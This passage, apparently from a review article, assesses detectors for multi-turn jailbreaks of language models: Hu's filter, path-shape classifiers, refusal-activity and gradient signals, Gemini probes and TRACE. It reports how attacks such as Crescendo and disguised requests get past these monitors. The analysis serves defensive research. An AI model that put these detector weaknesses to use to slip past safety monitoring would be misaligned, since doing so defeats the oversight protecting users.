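The last column understates how much the filter interferes with harmless questions. Hu and colleagues also applied it to MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and counted every blocked question as wrong. With a margin of 0.001, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0% to 62.7%, so the filter must have blocked 28% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. They recommend a margin of 0.0005, which should lower Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 6 to 10 points and reduces ActorAttack's success rate against that model from 42.5% to 5.5%. None of these tests measures false alarms in long, ordinary conversations.

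It is also unclear how much the conversation's history contributes to the filter's performance. Part of the filter's training looks one turn ahead, and without that part ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 13.5% to 38.5%. But the filter also beat Llama Guard at spotting harmful single prompts, which have no history. Running the filter on the same conversations with its state reset at every turn would separate its use of history from its ability to judge a single prompt, but the researchers don't report such a test.

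Other researchers got weaker results with the filter. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared it with their own defence on Llama-3.1-8B. The filter reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 45.0% to 7.5%, but reduced Crescendo's only from 74.2% to 60.0% and X-Teaming's from 90.8% to 85.8%. Across seven attacks, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 50.6%.

### The shape of the path as an early warning

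The shape of a conversation's path might also give a warning, whatever the topic. In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo conversations of up to eight turns with four models. They turned each message into a vector, using either word frequencies or an embedding model, and measured features of the path these vectors formed, such as its length and net displacement. Simple classifiers then predicted from these features which attacks had succeeded.

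The classifiers scored 0.99 at ranking successful attacks above failed ones, where guessing would score 0.5. That score came almost entirely from the number of turns, because successful attacks ended as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight.

Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six turns. The score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and with only the first two turns it was 0.61. At six turns, the classifiers caught about two thirds of the successful attacks, and about 30% of their alarms were correct. Since 22% of these conversations were successful attacks, those figures imply that the classifiers also flagged 40% to 46% of the failed ones. Even these results may overstate how well the classifiers predict success, because an attack that succeeded on turn six had its forbidden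 reply included in the six turns.

The early shape of a path is thus weakly related to whether an attack will succeed. Because every conversation in the study was an attack, the results do not show whether this shape can also distinguish attacks from ordinary conversations, and there is no false-alarm rate for harmless use.

### Why low refusal activity can't serve as an alarm

Detectors can also use signals from inside the model. Refusal activity falls during some jailbreaks, but a low value is a poor alarm because refusal activity is also low in harmless technical discussions and creative writing. A high value isn't much use either, since the model is then likely to refuse anyway. A sudden fall is also unreliable, because a user who moves on from a refused request to a recipe would cause one.

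Li and colleagues suggest combining two signs: a steady fall in refusal activity and a growing statistical link between an assigned role and the model's hidden states. They state that harmless conversations don't show this combination, but they don't test it as a detector. Fiction written in character could plausibly show both signs. They also propose watching the first one or two turns for a professional role combined with softened wording, but this could also flag real professionals. Since directions in the hidden states can change their meaning during a conversation, a threshold set on short prompts may not work later in the conversation.

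### Gradients in a conversation

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a different internal signal. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its error on a given text. The detector, GradSafe, pairs a user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for that reply. In a model trained to refuse, harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The score is the cosine between the new gradient and the average for known harmful requests:

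S(text) = cos(gradient for "Sure" after the text, average harmful gradient)

Sheta and colleagues applied this to conversations by scoring groups of consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score. They compared 537 human-written jailbreak conversations with two harmless sets: 183 conversations generated by a language model, and 2,000 real ones from WildChat with a similar mix of lengths.

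With three messages per group, the detector scored 0.98 against the generated conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. Choosing a threshold was a bigger problem, because the one that worked best on the generated conversations gave false alarms on 8.7% of them and 90.9% of the real ones. A few of those alarms may have been justified, since the researchers chose to keep some jailbreak text in the WildChat sample.

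They also varied how much of the conversation the detector scored at once. All the figures in this table use the real conversations as the harmless set.

| Text scored at once | Score, human-written attacks | Attacks caught at 10% false alarms | Score, successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user message | 0.81 | 51% | 0.50 |
| Three user messages | 0.76 | 40% | 0.31 |
| All user messages | 0.74 | 32% | 0.32 |

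Adding context made detection worse. Even in conversations with seven or more user messages, scoring one message at a time gave 0.86, while scoring them all together gave 0.74. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the gradients from harmless messages mask the gradient from a harmful one. Dilution can't be a general rule, though, because scoring all the messages together worked best on Qwen2.5-7B, even if its 0.59 was only a little better than guessing.

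The best setting would still be hard to use. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, then among 10,000 conversations the detector would catch about 5 of the 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be for a real attack.

On successful Crescendo attacks, the detector did no better than guessing with single messages. With more context it did much worse, rating ordinary conversations as more dangerous than the attacks. Length may explain part of this, because the Crescendo conversations averaged only about three user messages and a longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. But the detector did just as badly when it scored all the messages together, a method that doesn't depend on the highest single score. Sheta and colleagues point out that the harmful content in these attacks usually appears in the model's replies, which they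 left out of the detector's input so that it could stop an attack before the model writes anything.

### Production probes and very long inputs

Google has deployed probes on Gemini, its main chat model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. While developing them, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short inputs and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long harmful inputs contained one harmful request among large amounts of code, and the long harmless ones were ordinary coding requests padded in the same way.

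The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed and the share of harmless inputs it flagged. The harmless conversations in the last column are about computer security and resemble the attacks.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long coding requests flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
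| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Probe using the peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The probe that averages over all tokens fails on long inputs because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. If 100 tokens score +5 and 900,000 score −1, the mean is still about −1. Using the highest score from any short stretch of text solves this problem, but a long text contains many stretches, and any of them can cause a false alarm. The windowed attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, computes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. It found almost all of the long attacks and flagged few of the long coding requests. Training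 an attention probe on long inputs gave a similar overall error but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Conversations remained harder than long inputs, even though the training data included conversations. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 11.5% of the harmless security conversations. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 harmless conversations, in which case the probe would have flagged seven. Kramár and colleagues generated these conversations artificially, and the experience with WildChat suggests that real ones could give quite different results.

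Probes need little extra computation because they use hidden states the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using a probe to classify the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

These probes check only the user's input. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the model's reply in the context of the full conversation. It can therefore catch a reply that looks harmless by itself, which the gradient detector could not do with Crescendo. Anthropic's existing input classifiers could do this without special training. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) also consider the replies, and look for the earliest turn at which the whole exchange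 would give the user enough to cause harm.

### Reasoning about the conversation in words

Miah and colleagues' defence, also called TRACE, trains a chat model to write an assessment of the conversation before each reply. The model first lists which of 11 signs of manipulation it finds, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then describes a harmless and a harmful interpretation of what the user wants, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, engages cautiously at 3 and declines at 4 or 5.

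On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of the seven attacks fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. Two of the attack methods were absent from training, and their success rates fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The model fully answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, compared with 93.0% before the training. The same training reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. The written assessment took about 250 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 520 during attacks.

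The results by turn are the best evidence in these studies that a detector can follow the course of a conversation without constant false alarms. During attacks, the model found signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In ordinary conversations, the rate stayed near zero at every turn. However, an attacker's later messages are often more explicit, so the latest message alone might produce much of this rise. The harmless prompts on sensitive subjects were single messages, so it is still unknown how often TRACE would interrupt a long, harmless conversation like the security course.

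The reasoning doesn't fully explain the lower attack success rates, because 29.0% of attacks still succeeded against a version of the model that wrote the same kind of assessment but had only the first stage of training. Since TRACE works with the text, its success doesn't show that the path of the hidden states contains any information beyond the text.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A detector that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers know about it. Hu and colleagues tested an attacker that used their filter's scores, and Crescendo's success rate on GPT-3.5 with the filter in place rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. But this attacker chose the messages that the filter rated most dangerous, so the test shows little about attackers who try to avoid detection.

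Sheta and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to their detector, and Crescendo defeated it without adapting. Ozmen and Majumdar analysed finished conversations, in which the attacker had no detector to avoid. The attacks on TRACE could respond to the model's replies and try again, but none was designed to manipulate the written assessment. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the assessment's format or list of signs might be able to manipulate it. Repeated attempts alone weakened TRACE, with the single-message attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeding on 11.7% of goals within three tries and 38.3% within ten.

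Kramár and colleagues had another model disguise harmful requests without giving it feedback from the probes. Their selected probe missed 42.5% of the disguised requests, about five times the rate for plain ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) tested its defence, a learned barrier that steers a model's hidden states, against attacks optimised against the defended model. It held up better than circuit breakers. Stronger steering reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to zero and often, but not always, improved protection against adaptive ones. Anthropic tested the exchange classifier with people, who looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People can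 change their approach after every failure, so this is a more realistic test than replaying a fixed set of attacks.
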